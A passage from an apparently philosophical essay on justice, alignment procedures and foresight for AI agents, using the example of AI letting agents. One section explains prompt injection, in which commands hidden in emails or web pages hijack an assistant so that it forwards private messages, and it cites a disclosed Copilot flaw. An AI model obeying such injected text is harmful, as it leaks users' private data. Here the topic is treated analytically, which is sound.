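The assumption of stable identity fails here, even if the artificial person is no cleverer or stronger than its neighbours and depends on them just as much. "One person, one vote" requires persons who are separate and easy to count, and it works only if no citizen can produce like-minded voters at will. Parents can produce future voters, but slowly, and their children often disagree with them. Dividing money equally raises the same problem. If the town divides £1,001,000 equally, each of its original 1,001 citizens gets £1,000 before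 the copying but about £500 after it.

When a rule fails, we can often go back to the principle behind it, as when "first come, first served" fails and we ask what would give people a fair opportunity. Here the principle is that each person should have an equal say, but the town can't apply it because it doesn't know how many persons there are. More physical facts wouldn't settle the number, just as they didn't settle whether some patients on the first ventilators were dead.

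The town could pass a law that treats copies like immigrants, who can vote only after existing citizens admit them. This would protect the human majority, but it would also let that majority decide whether another group's offspring could ever vote. We would condemn such a law if that group were human. The law might still be the best policy available, but it would not answer the theoretical question.

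### Does a person have to feel anything?

Most people who write about the moral status of AI tie it to sentience, as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer did for animals. If nothing can feel good or bad to a being, it is hard to see how anyone could harm it. On this view, the town should never have given its non-sentient citizen the vote, and it wrongs nobody by refusing votes to the copies.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar respond by imagining a system that has both moral powers but no feelings, until an upgrade makes it as sentient as a shrimp. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade turns something with the moral standing of a chair into a full citizen, which seems far too large an effect for so small a change. But a small change can have a large effect when it meets the last of several conditions, as when the final signature on a contract makes it binding on everyone who signed. A defender of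 the sentience requirement can say that personhood requires both the moral powers and a subject who experiences something.

The argument about the shared surplus has a similar gap. It shows that a being could cooperate fairly without feelings, but not that the ability to cooperate fairly is enough to give it moral claims. Rawls developed his definition for human citizens, who have both the two powers and feelings, so he never had to say whether the powers or the feelings would matter in a being that had one without the other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar make a good case that his theory leads to accepting artificial persons. Someone who is sure that only beings with feelings matter may take that as a reason to doubt the theory.

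Present agents might have some moral standing even if they are not persons. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that things may already go better or worse for some agents, whether or not they are conscious. Their main example is the agents in a simulated town called Smallville, one of which had a written goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents and asked what activities they would like. Many philosophers think that wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, given what one believes. If so, the agent wanted a party, and if well-being consists in getting what one wants, a good party was good for the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't claim to have proved this. Even if they are right, well-being would only give the agent interests that others should take into account, as they should an animal's, and would not make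 it a citizen.

### People harmed now

Another objection is that debating artificial persons draws attention away from people whom algorithms are already harming. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) mentions Black defendants whom a risk-assessment tool wrongly rated as dangerous, and women whose job applications Amazon's experimental recruiting software marked down. The paper compares research on robot rights and moral status with research on reducing bias.

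| | Moral status of AI | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | 9,694 | 8,769 |
| Grants per publication | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Policy documents per publication | 0.014 | 0.103 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides see a mismatch between what scholars discuss and what institutions act on, but they accept that the figures don't show one topic displacing the other. The figures could even be reassuring, since bias gets three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents relative to research. Lazar's 2025 essay made the related point that whether concern for one issue reduces concern for another is an empirical question. The objection also concerns what philosophers should work on first. Our theories might be inadequate for artificial persons even if defendants and job applicants deserve attention sooner.

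### Unequal human beings

Rough equality has never described everyone, since babies, people with severe intellectual disabilities and animals can't bargain with healthy adults or resist them. Rawls said that children count because they can develop the moral powers, but he put off a full discussion of people who never will. Eva Kittay argued that a theory that begins with independent adults neglects people who need care and those who look after them, although everyone is completely dependent at some point in life. Martha Nussbaum argued that a just society must secure certain basic capabilities for all its members, such as bodily health and control over their surroundings, whether or not they can give anything in return. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka have proposed different kinds of political standing for different animals, so some work already exists on societies with more than one kind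 of member.

The history of the equality condition is another reason to distrust it. Right after describing his powerless creatures, Hume observed that Europeans had imagined themselves just as far above the "Indians" and had thrown off "all restraints of justice" towards them. Cruise notes in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice* that many readers find Hume's view of the scope of justice implausibly narrow. Estlund (2016) argues in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?* that justice might still apply even among morally flawless people. So justice would not necessarily stop applying if AI changed the circumstances that Hume and Rawls described.

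Powerful AI could also reverse Hume's example. If artificial persons became much stronger than we are, we would be the weak rational creatures, and on Hume's account we could hope for their kindness but not claim justice from them. Kittay's and Nussbaum's theories handle this case better, because they don't make anyone's claims depend on an ability to fight back. These theories can explain what artificial persons would owe us, but they can't supply a self-interested reason to honour our claims, which human beings have with one another because they are roughly equal in power.

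Work on disability and animals therefore addresses much of the worry about unequal power and dependence. It helps less with the copying of artificial persons, because someone who needs constant care is still one person. Lazar's argument that our theories are inadequate is strongest on identity.

### Agents that only act for others

AI agents today work for people and companies, and almost nobody treats them as citizens. A tenant who runs 1,000 copies of her agent is still one tenant, with one vote and one need for a home. Her own duties also limit what the copies may do. In his Imbue interview, Lazar warned that if developers align agents only with their users' interests, the agents will do things for users that the users may not do themselves. Some customs will need to change. For example, a council that receives 1,000 thoughtful letters can no longer assume that many residents care about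 the issue. But it can ask for one letter per verified resident without needing a new theory of democracy.

However, Lazar's 2025 argument also covers AI systems that are not persons but radically change what some of their users can do. The clearest danger is to mutual dependence. Employers have always needed workers' labour, so they have had to offer something in return. If a few owners could use agents and robots to run their farms, factories and security, they might need almost nothing from anyone else. Hume wrote that a completely self-sufficient being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. A theory that bases justice on mutual advantage might therefore imply that such owners owe other people very little.

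Rawls's theory fares better, because he doesn't make a citizen's fair share depend on how much she produces, and Nussbaum's theory doesn't rely on mutual advantage at all. The end of mutual dependence would thus count against some theories of justice but not others. Present agents are far from ending that dependence. Even at the lettings firm Dwelly, people are involved in many of the steps in a tenancy, and landlords still need tenants who earn enough to pay the rent.

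## The view that fair procedures can settle what theories cannot

Countries have laws on abortion, inheritance and tax even though their citizens have never agreed on a moral theory. They settle these questions by votes and court rulings, which the losing side can often accept without changing its mind. Some philosophers want to choose the principles for AI agents in a similar way. They can agree with Lazar that we lack an adequate theory, or at least a theory that everybody could accept, and still deny that we need one.

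### Gabriel's argument from disagreement

The best-known version of this view predates agents built on language models. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks which values developers should build into AI systems and gives two reasons for not trying to find the true moral theory and program it in. First, no existing theory is likely to be the whole truth, since each of the main Western candidates either has implications that almost everyone finds wrong or leaves too much undecided. Second, even someone who had found the truth couldn't persuade everyone else of it by evidence and argument. People who reason carefully still reach different views about how to live, which Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one of those views into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it, which Gabriel thinks could become a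 form of domination.

The argument about persuasion is the stronger of the two, because it would hold even if moral philosophers found the correct theory. Gabriel therefore asks how people who continue to disagree could fairly choose principles for AI. These principles would only need to cover AI, and people could accept them for different reasons.

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Confucian and Western thought. But the rights with the widest support, such as the right not to suffer violence, don't help an agent decide which flat to put at the top of a list. A right to housing would give it more guidance but has less support. Codes of AI ethics have a similar weakness. A 2019 review of 84 of them found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but deep disagreement about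 what the principles meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa and South America had little part in them.

Gabriel also considers asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Another approach he considers is letting people vote. He doesn't choose one approach over the others, and suggests combining them.

### The fair treatment of claims

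In *A Matter of Principle*, a talk on a paper he wrote with Geoff Keeling of Google, Gabriel (2025) argues that two common goals for AI systems give too little guidance when an agent affects several people. One is to do what the user intends, and the other is to be helpful, honest and harmless. The tenant's agent can get her the flat while being helpful and honest. Whether it harms the applicant who never gets a reply depends on what that applicant was entitled to, and the goal of being harmless doesn't specify that.

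His deeper objection is that neither goal adequately addresses the need to justify the agent's conduct to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling would have AI systems follow principles that result from a process that treats everyone's claims fairly. On this view, an agent could be misaligned even while doing exactly what its user wanted.

It's hard to say how to treat claims fairly when some are stronger than others. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that takes up Gabriel's 2020 paper, draws on the philosopher John Broome, who held that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two people want the same flat, and one has twice as strong a claim because she is homeless. Since the flat can't be divided, a lottery could give her a two-thirds chance of getting it and the other applicant one third. Many people would say instead that the stronger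 claim should win. Others would say that need is irrelevant and the landlord may choose whom he likes. Gabriel and Keeling's proposal therefore requires an answer to a question about fairness on which people also disagree.

### Experiments with the veil of ignorance

The people in Rawls's thought experiment don't know their own place in society, a condition he called the "veil of ignorance". Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested whether a simple version of this condition changes the principle people choose for an AI assistant (*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, 2023). They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of 2,101.

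Each participant joined a group of four whose other members were really computer programs. Each member had a field, some with many more trees than others, and participants earned a bonus for harvesting trees. They chose whether an AI assistant would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields, or help those who were worst off. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and the rest found out afterwards.

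| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds of helping the worst off, veil compared with no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 times as high |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 times as high |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were programs | 4.5 times as high |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

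The first figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6, so the two large studies are a better guide.

Weidinger and colleagues then gave each participant a new field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off and now stood to lose by it, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had chosen without it. People who had chosen the largest harvest mostly abandoned it once it stopped suiting them, and the veil made little difference (29% kept to it with the veil and 33% without).

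In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%, and their politics for less. But they gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

The fifth study gives reason for caution about using the veil to write real principles. Without the words "most disadvantaged", the veil had no clear effect on participants' choices, even though they could still see from a chart who would gain under each principle. The researchers also offered only two principles, so participants in the tree game could not choose the mixture that many people had preferred in earlier experiments on income, which guaranteed everyone a minimum and then made the total as large as possible.

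The veil also leaves an old dispute unsettled. In the earlier example of 100 flat-hunters, 60 gained £50 a month from AI agents and 40 lost £60. The economist John Harsanyi, who proposed a kind of veil before Rawls did, thought a rational person behind it would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. The average here is a gain of £6, so that person would allow the agents, if money is a good measure of welfare. Rawls thought people would look at the worst position, a loss of £60, and refuse. Most participants behind the veil sided with Rawls, but that doesn't show he was right. Weidinger and colleagues say results like theirs can inform the moral debate but not settle it.

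### Appropriateness and richer values

Joel Leibo and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, doubt that people who live together need to agree on values. In a 2024 theory of appropriateness, they argue that people mostly decide what to do by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. They learn the answer from conventions, which last because people punish those who break them. What is appropriate therefore depends on the setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in an email about unpaid rent. In later work the group recommended that different communities set and revise their own standards for AI. Even without a theory of lying, tenants and landlords in one city might accept a bluff about a rival flat as haggling but treat a false claim about income as cheating.

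This is plausible as an account of how people get along, but it gives us no way to judge whether a convention is good. Landlords who turned tenants away because of their race were often following a convention that their neighbours enforced. We can only criticise those landlords by appealing to something other than what was locally appropriate.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also bases standards on social roles, but it argues that the people affected should agree on those standards. It also argues that preferences don't adequately represent people's values, partly because some values can't be ranked on a single scale.

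*Full-Stack Alignment* applies a similar criticism to institutions as well as to AI systems. A person joins a social network hoping for meaningful connection. The platform records a daily active user, its advertisers record an impression and its investors see quarterly revenue. All three can do well by their own measures while the user stays lonely. The paper proposes recording values in a "thick" form that includes why people care about something and how it fits with their other commitments. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings look like a difference in taste. A thick record would show that one group cares about finding the truth and the other about people's dignity, which gives them something to discuss. Written principles can also mention such reasons, but *Full-Stack Alignment* argues that plain text has too little structure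 for reliable moral reasoning.

The proposal is still mostly theoretical. It also depends on separating real values from fads and addictions, and a devoted gambler may not accept how its designers make that distinction.

### Weighing theories by how likely they are

One could also give each rival theory some weight instead of avoiding them all. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that we should treat doubt about morality much like doubt about the weather. Someone who isn't sure which theory is right should consider how likely she thinks each one is and how much is at stake if it's true. Where the scores that the theories give her options are comparable, she should choose the option with the highest expected score.

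Suppose a city official has to decide whether to permit AI letting agents. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which permission scores +10, and 0.4 in one on which it scores −20. A ban scores 0 on both. The expected score of permission is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she should ban the agents.

Halving the scale of the theory that opposes permission leaves its ranking of the options unchanged, but permission now gets −10 and the expected score is 6 − 4 = +2, so the official should permit the agents. The verdict changes as soon as one unit on the opposing theory's scale is worth less than three quarters of a unit on the other's. Neither theory specifies how to convert between the scales. If one measures well-being and the other measures freedom from unaccountable power, the official can know every fact about the rental market and still not know how to compare the two.

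MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recognise this problem. For theories whose scales have no common unit, they propose adjusting the scales so that each theory's scores have the same spread. With only two options, the more probable theory then always wins, so the official permits the agents. But if the spread depends on which options are under discussion, adding another can reverse the result. Suppose someone proposes closing every letting website, which the theory that favours agents scores at −40 and the other at −5. Both theories rank this below a simple ban. But the −40 widens the spread of the first theory's scores, so after the adjustment its preference for permission counts for less, and the ban wins. The official could measure the spread over all possible options, but would then have to decide which options to count as possible.

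*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) avoids a single scale by using duties to determine which actions are acceptable and consequences to choose among them. The official would still have to decide whether permitting the agents breaches a duty.

Gabriel objects that weighing theories this way doesn't address disagreement between people. On the original scores, permission wins if the credence in the theory that favours it is above two thirds. A colleague with a credence of 0.7 gets 7 − 6 = +1 and would permit the agents. The official could be completely rational and still have no argument that her colleague must accept, so the city needs a fair way to decide between them. Gabriel makes the same objection to a "parliament" of moral theories, where each theory has influence in proportion to its probability. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*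 supports a parliamentary approach to AI, starting from the challenge that the evolutionary origins of our values pose to our confidence in those values. Weighing theories may well help one person make up her mind, but the procedural view is about what a group should do.

### Who takes part and who sets the agenda

A company that trains a model on a written list of principles has to decide whose views go into it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) asks whether the list should represent average opinion, expert judgement, democratic consensus, basic rights or the interests of the most vulnerable. Each answer implies that different people should take part in the decision. A vote among a city's residents on AI rental agents would leave out people who hope to move there next year, although they may have the most to lose.

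The order in which a group considers its options can matter as much as who takes part. Suppose three residents have to choose how agents should allocate flats, and they rank the options as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Speed | Lottery | Need |
| Ben | Lottery | Need | Speed |
| Cara | Need | Speed | Lottery |

Speed beats lottery by two votes to one, lottery beats need, and need beats speed. If the chair holds a vote between two of these options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. For example, starting with speed against lottery makes need win. The chair can therefore choose the result by choosing the order of the votes, even though each vote is fair. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every problem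 of this kind.

Anyone who asks the public for its views must also choose the question. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) builds on studies showing that people don't always judge humans and AI systems alike. A survey about what a human letting agent should do may therefore produce different rules from one about what software should do.

AI companies have made these choices in their own consultations. When OpenAI funded experiments in public input in 2023, it wrote in its call for projects that laws encode values and norms. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* suggests that this is probably why most teams produced general principles for AI to follow. Such principles don't specify what counts as upholding them, or what a system should do when two of them conflict. In August 2025 OpenAI reported on a later exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world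 judged possible answers from its models. They largely agreed with the company's published rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. But OpenAI had set the task and decided which disagreements to act on.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that the main current methods of alignment don't give people who disagree a good reason to accept the results. One possible reason would be that the results are likely to be right. Researchers sometimes defend the wisdom of crowds with Condorcet's jury theorem. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A biopsy can show which dermatologists were right about a mole, but no such test exists for whether a driverless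 car should protect a child rather than an old man, so we can't tell whether each voter's chance of being right on that question is above or below 50%.

The other possible reason is political, like a voter's reason to accept the result when her candidate loses. Schuster and Kilov argue that just letting the public contribute doesn't give people such a reason. An election decides who takes office, but a company can ignore its own survey. Lazar made much the same objection to Facebook's Oversight Board.

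### The case against "democratizing AI"

One response is to give the public more power over AI. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes this in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, first published in 2022. He doubts that AI in general needs the kind of legitimacy that democratic participation provides, and points out that legislatures, courts and regulators already govern much of what people do with it. Participation also takes time and money, which can add to injustice. An applicant who works evenings won't attend a consultation on AI letting agents, while a landlords' association can pay someone to go. Participants may also have moral blind spots. Himmelreich thinks involving more people is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt calls for participation. He would rather make the officials and agencies that already take collective decisions more democratic.

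His point about cost is a good argument against open meetings but a weaker one against a citizens' assembly, which can choose its members by lot and pay them. His point about existing institutions works best within one country, because a model may have users in a hundred countries and no legislature represents them all. On legitimacy, Lazar would reply that a platform with enough control over how people find homes already governs them.

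Defenders of participation can also argue that it matters apart from its results. A developer who designs an excellent system without listening to anyone still treats the people it affects as recipients of a service, when they are owed a justification. Himmelreich could agree and say that a democratic regulator provides that justification on everyone's behalf. Both sides would then accept that a fair procedure is needed but disagree about which procedure is fair.

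### Does a fair procedure need a theory of fairness?

Philosophers also disagree about whether a procedure has to involve the people affected. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a rule by reasoning alone and justifying it in argument with those it affects. Someone behind a veil of ignorance can do the first, but may not think of an objection to fast automatic letting that an applicant who cares for a disabled parent could raise. Recent proposals would have AI systems anticipate such objections. So far, simulations with language models fall short of the standards for deliberation and representation on contested moral questions. Gabriel and Franklin suggest centring one such proposal on impartial deliberation in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*. Choosing between a veil, an assembly and a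 simulation means taking a position on what fairness requires.

The procedural view isn't circular, because people with no complete theory of justice can still agree that landlords alone shouldn't write the rules for letting agents, just as they can recognise a rigged trial without a philosophy of law. Ruling out bad procedures takes less agreement than judging every result, but it still takes some. Gabriel assumes that people are free and equal, a moral claim that not everyone accepts.

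A harder problem is whether a fair procedure makes its result right. Rawls contrasted gambling with criminal trials. If the bets were fair and nobody cheated, whatever money the players end up with is fairly theirs. But in a trial, the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a jury that follows every rule can still convict an innocent person. If choosing principles for AI is like gambling, we don't need a theory to judge the outcome. Gabriel, though, says that a good process should deal with widespread moral error, since people in the past accepted serious injustices. That makes choosing principles more like a trial. A fair vote could approve agents that reject every family on welfare benefits, and those families could reasonably object to the result even if they agreed that the vote was fair.

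The participants need standards too. A tenant on a citizens' assembly about letting agents, for example, hears the figures for the 100 flat-hunters and then has to vote. Knowing that the assembly will count her vote fairly doesn't help her decide how to cast it. She still has to ask whether the gains justify the losses, which is the question utilitarians, contractualists and Rawlsians were trying to answer.

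## Whether effects can be judged before they are known

The tenant on the citizens' assembly heard the figures for the 100 flat-hunters before she voted. A real city would have to decide about AI letting agents without such figures. The first question that divides the five views is whether agents are hard to judge because we don't know their effects or because we lack standards for judging them. People who think only facts are missing can recommend waiting for them, but waiting has effects too, and agents may be hard to remove by the time anyone has measured what they do. Officials therefore have to judge effects they can't yet know, and it is unclear whether they need better evidence or better theory to do so.

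### Too early to know or too late to change

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. A British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads, and people built cities around cars before they understood how cars would affect those cities.

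A city could easily regulate AI letting agents today. It could, for example, require every listing to stay open for 48 hours, so that people who read listings after work had a chance to apply. But nobody knows whether that rule would do more good than harm. Somebody may know in ten years, but by then landlords may have dismissed the staff who used to answer the phone, which would make the AI agents harder to regulate.

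Waiting might not produce the knowledge either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension between knowledge and control is more fundamental than the problem of timing that Collingridge described. Other scholars emphasize uncertainty itself. If rents rise after AI agents come into use, researchers could disagree for years about whether the cause was the agents, interest rates or a shortage of new homes.

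Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer options they could correct, where mistakes would show up early and cost little to fix. He didn't think better prediction would solve the problem. Following his advice can be expensive, since a landlord who keeps human staff in case the AI agents fail has to pay for both. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reread his work in light of more recent concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

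### Nordmann's objection to speculation

One could try to escape the dilemma by working out the ethics of a technology in advance. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised ethicists who were doing this for nanotechnology. He thought many of their arguments had an "if and then" form. The "if" introduces something that might become possible, such as a link between brains and computers, and the "then" states a problem that demands attention now. In his view, this leads readers to treat a possibility as something on its way. Nordmann also thought that ethical attention is scarce, and that speculation wastes it on imaginary technologies when real ones need it.

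Arguments about agents can easily call for action today on the basis of a future that nobody has shown is likely. An example is the argument that schools must start teaching bargaining, because tenants would forget how to bargain if agents came to negotiate every rent.

Nordmann's objection works only against arguments that start from a hypothetical and then treat it as fact. In his 2024 paper, Lazar asks us to suppose that a billionaire buys the company behind a popular AI companion and has every companion quietly nudge its users towards his politics. This may never happen, but the example depends on the fact that a company can already change the personality and aims of all its companions at once by changing their instructions. A regulator could act on that fact without believing that the billionaire scenario will happen.

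### Hazards instead of predictions

Lazar answered the critics of speculation in his 2025 essay. He concedes a good deal to them. Writers predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap everyone in filter bubbles, that targeted adverts would turn people into puppets, and that AI-written text would destroy democratic institutions, and he thinks they were all too confident. But he argues that looking ahead is still worthwhile when four conditions hold:

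1. The technology is improving quickly.
2. A research discovery could reach the whole of society soon afterwards.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcome in advance.

He thinks AI meets all four. AI differs most from cloning or nanotechnology on the fourth, because developers can build protections into an AI system itself, whereas an ethicist can do little more than advise for or against a medical treatment. The second condition is the most contested, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly. Lazar replies that the companies doing the research already own or finance much of the software people use, and can update it for billions of people overnight. He also expects adoption to be uneven, and so far it has been. Programmers took up agents quickly, while most shoppers still don't trust them with a payment.

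Lazar limits speculation to the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI systems and institutions. Within it, he asks ethicists to look for hazards and opportunities rather than predict how things will turn out overall. These are features of a system that make bad or good results more likely, but not inevitable. For example, agents greatly extend what their users can do, and a few large platforms dominate the economy in which companies will deploy them. Agents will therefore tend to concentrate power, although a law or a rival technology could still prevent it.

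He cites discrimination by machine-learning systems as a case where this approach succeeded. Researchers showed early on that careless use of such systems would disadvantage minorities. Developers corrected some systems, and in his view the harm has so far been smaller than readers of that research might have feared. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because people who issue a warning can say they predicted the harm if it occurs and helped prevent it if it doesn't. Researchers would have to compare systems whose developers acted on the warnings with similar systems whose developers ignored them.

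Lazar suspects that AI that transforms every part of society is near enough for its ethics to be worked out in advance, because it would probably resemble today's systems, come from today's companies, and enter a world much like the present one. He accepts that if these assumptions are wrong, this work is neither feasible nor urgent.

His method lets ethicists rely less on prediction but makes them rely more on standards, because they have to weigh the hazards and opportunities it lists. If a city learns that agents tend to concentrate power and also tend to save tenants time, it still has to decide how much concentration of power to accept for the sake of the time saved.

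### Cluelessness

Even if a city could measure everything that matters within a few years, it would not know the later effects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined this kind of ignorance in a 2016 paper. Almost anything we do has effects that continue for centuries. Helping someone across a road delays a few cars, which slightly changes when some of the drivers conceive their children. That changes who will be born, and one of those people's descendants might become a tyrant.

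Greaves argues that this case needn't trouble us. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant if we help than if we don't, so we can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. She calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect large good effects and reasons to expect large bad ones, but no idea how to weigh them against each other. Her main example is a donation to a charity that saves lives cheaply. The donation also affects the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in ways we can partly describe but not add up.

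AI agents that let flats can create both simple and complex cluelessness. Which flat a tenant gets affects whom she meets and marries, which is a case of simple cluelessness. The complex kind arises if the agents make moving much easier. More people may then reach better jobs, with gains that could grow for decades, but fewer people could stay anywhere long enough to know their neighbours. A city official has a reason to expect each effect but no sensible way to compare their size over a century.

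Some philosophers, including James Lenman, have used cluelessness as an argument against consequentialism. They argue that if the right act is the one with the best results and nobody can ever know the results, the theory is at fault because it can't guide us. A consequentialist can reply that her theory explains what makes one outcome better than another, even when we can't tell which outcome we will get. Other theories face the same problem, since anyone who cares about future generations at all must care how the market affects them. A person who objects to an agent's bluff because it is a lie needs no forecast, but that objection doesn't help a city decide whether to allow agents that don't lie.

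### Choosing under two possible futures

Suppose AI letting agents will prove either benign or harmful, and a city can permit them widely, permit them with limits or ban them. The invented scores below measure how good each result would be for the city as a whole. An option's regret is how far its score falls below the best option's score in the same future.

| | Agents prove benign | Agents prove harmful | Worst result | Largest regret |
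|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide permission | 100 | −80 | −80 | 80 |
| Permission with limits | 60 | −10 | −10 | 40 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

An official who wants the highest expected value has to estimate the chance, p, that agents are benign. Wide permission is then worth 100p − 80(1 − p), or 180p − 80. Permission with limits is worth 60p − 10(1 − p), or 70p − 10, and a ban is worth 0. So she should permit agents widely if p is above 7/11 (about 64%), permit them with limits if p is between 1/7 (about 14%) and 7/11, and ban them if p is lower.

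She doesn't always need a precise estimate. If she can say only that p is between 30% and 60%, limits are the best option across the whole range. If the range is 30% to 80%, she can rule out a ban but can't choose between the other two options.

A second official distrusts all such estimates and compares only the worst outcome each option could have. This rule, called maximin, leads him to the ban. A third wants to avoid a choice that looks terrible in hindsight, so she follows minimax regret. She works out how far each option could fall short of whatever would have turned out best, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is permission with limits.

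If the three officials knew which future was coming, they would agree, because wide permission is best in one future and a ban in the other. So if we test a difficulty by asking whether it would remain once we knew every relevant fact, the officials seem to lack only facts. But they have to act before they know, and which rule they should use in the meantime depends on how much risk a city may take with people's homes, which no fact about the rental market can settle. The test therefore misses a problem with their standards that arises only because they lack facts.

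Rawls defended maximin only for cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees, and might find the worst result of the other options intolerable. A tenant who could end up homeless may be in that position, but a city as a whole probably isn't. A city that always followed maximin would ban almost every new technology, since nearly all of them might do some harm. Expected value suits an official who has good estimates and makes many decisions of a similar size. Philosophers have argued about these rules for decades, using examples such as pesticides and power stations, so the disagreement is not evidence that AI agents need new theories.

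Collingridge's advice strengthens the case for starting small. Suppose the scores build up evenly over ten years. The city allows agents with limits for one year, learns whether they are benign or harmful, and then either lifts the limits or bans agents. If agents are benign, the city gets 6 for the first year and 90 for the other nine. If they are harmful, it loses 1. The expected value of the trial is 96p − (1 − p), or 97p − 1, which is better than a ban whenever p is above about 1%. If the city couldn't reverse wide permission once landlords depended on it, the trial would also be better than wide permission unless p were above about 95%.

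The calculation assumes that one year with limits is enough to learn how agents affect the market. But a trial in which few tenants have agents may look harmless even if the market would go badly once most tenants had them.

The scores also depend on moral judgements. The market with 60 winners and 40 losers scored +£600 or −£600 depending on the weight given to the poorer group, so two officials could see the same outcome and disagree about whether agents had proved benign. An official unsure which moral theory to use would need to assign probabilities to the theories as well as to the possible futures.

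### Lazar's forecasts after two years

Lazar's 2024 paper is a small test of foresight. Lazar was writing about the following five to ten years, so it is early to judge his accuracy, and he gave no probabilities to score.

Lazar was right about the danger of attackers hijacking agents. Language models don't clearly distinguish between instructions and the text they read, so an attacker can hide a command in an email or web page. This is called prompt injection. Lazar imagined an assistant that sorts a person's email until someone hijacks it and has it forward her private messages. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed a very similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, where a single email could make the assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been harmed. That December OpenAI said prompt injection would probably never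 be completely solved.

But Lazar also thought this weakness ruled out "universal intermediaries" for the time being, and companies released agents that read email, browse and shop without waiting for a solution. They often had these agents ask the user to approve risky steps, even though this makes the agents less convenient.

He wrote that the major platforms would "undoubtedly" stop agents from browsing their sites on users' behalf. Amazon has blocked outside shopping agents, and in November 2025 it sued the AI company Perplexity over one. Etsy and Walmart instead agreed in autumn 2025 to sell through ChatGPT. Whether a platform blocks agents seems to depend on whether it expects to lose or gain customers.

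He expected AI companions to be the first of his three roles to become widespread, and they were. In a 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers said they had tried one. He predicted this better than most observers, although companies such as Replika and Character.AI already had many users when he wrote. He left open whether companions would be good for people, which depends partly on how we count preferences that the companions helped to create. His second role, an agent that guards a person's attention online, has hardly appeared, but programmers use agents that come close to the universal intermediary he placed last.

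Lazar was better at identifying what could go wrong than at predicting what companies would do about it. Three forecasts by one philosopher are little evidence, but they fit his later advice to look for hazards rather than predict overall effects.

### What forecasters get right

Larger tests have had similar results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts for the end of 2025 by 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. Their median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about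 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects, and recommends collecting more.

Progress in 2026 was then faster than most forecasters had expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts, including his own, against what happened. In August 2025 he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

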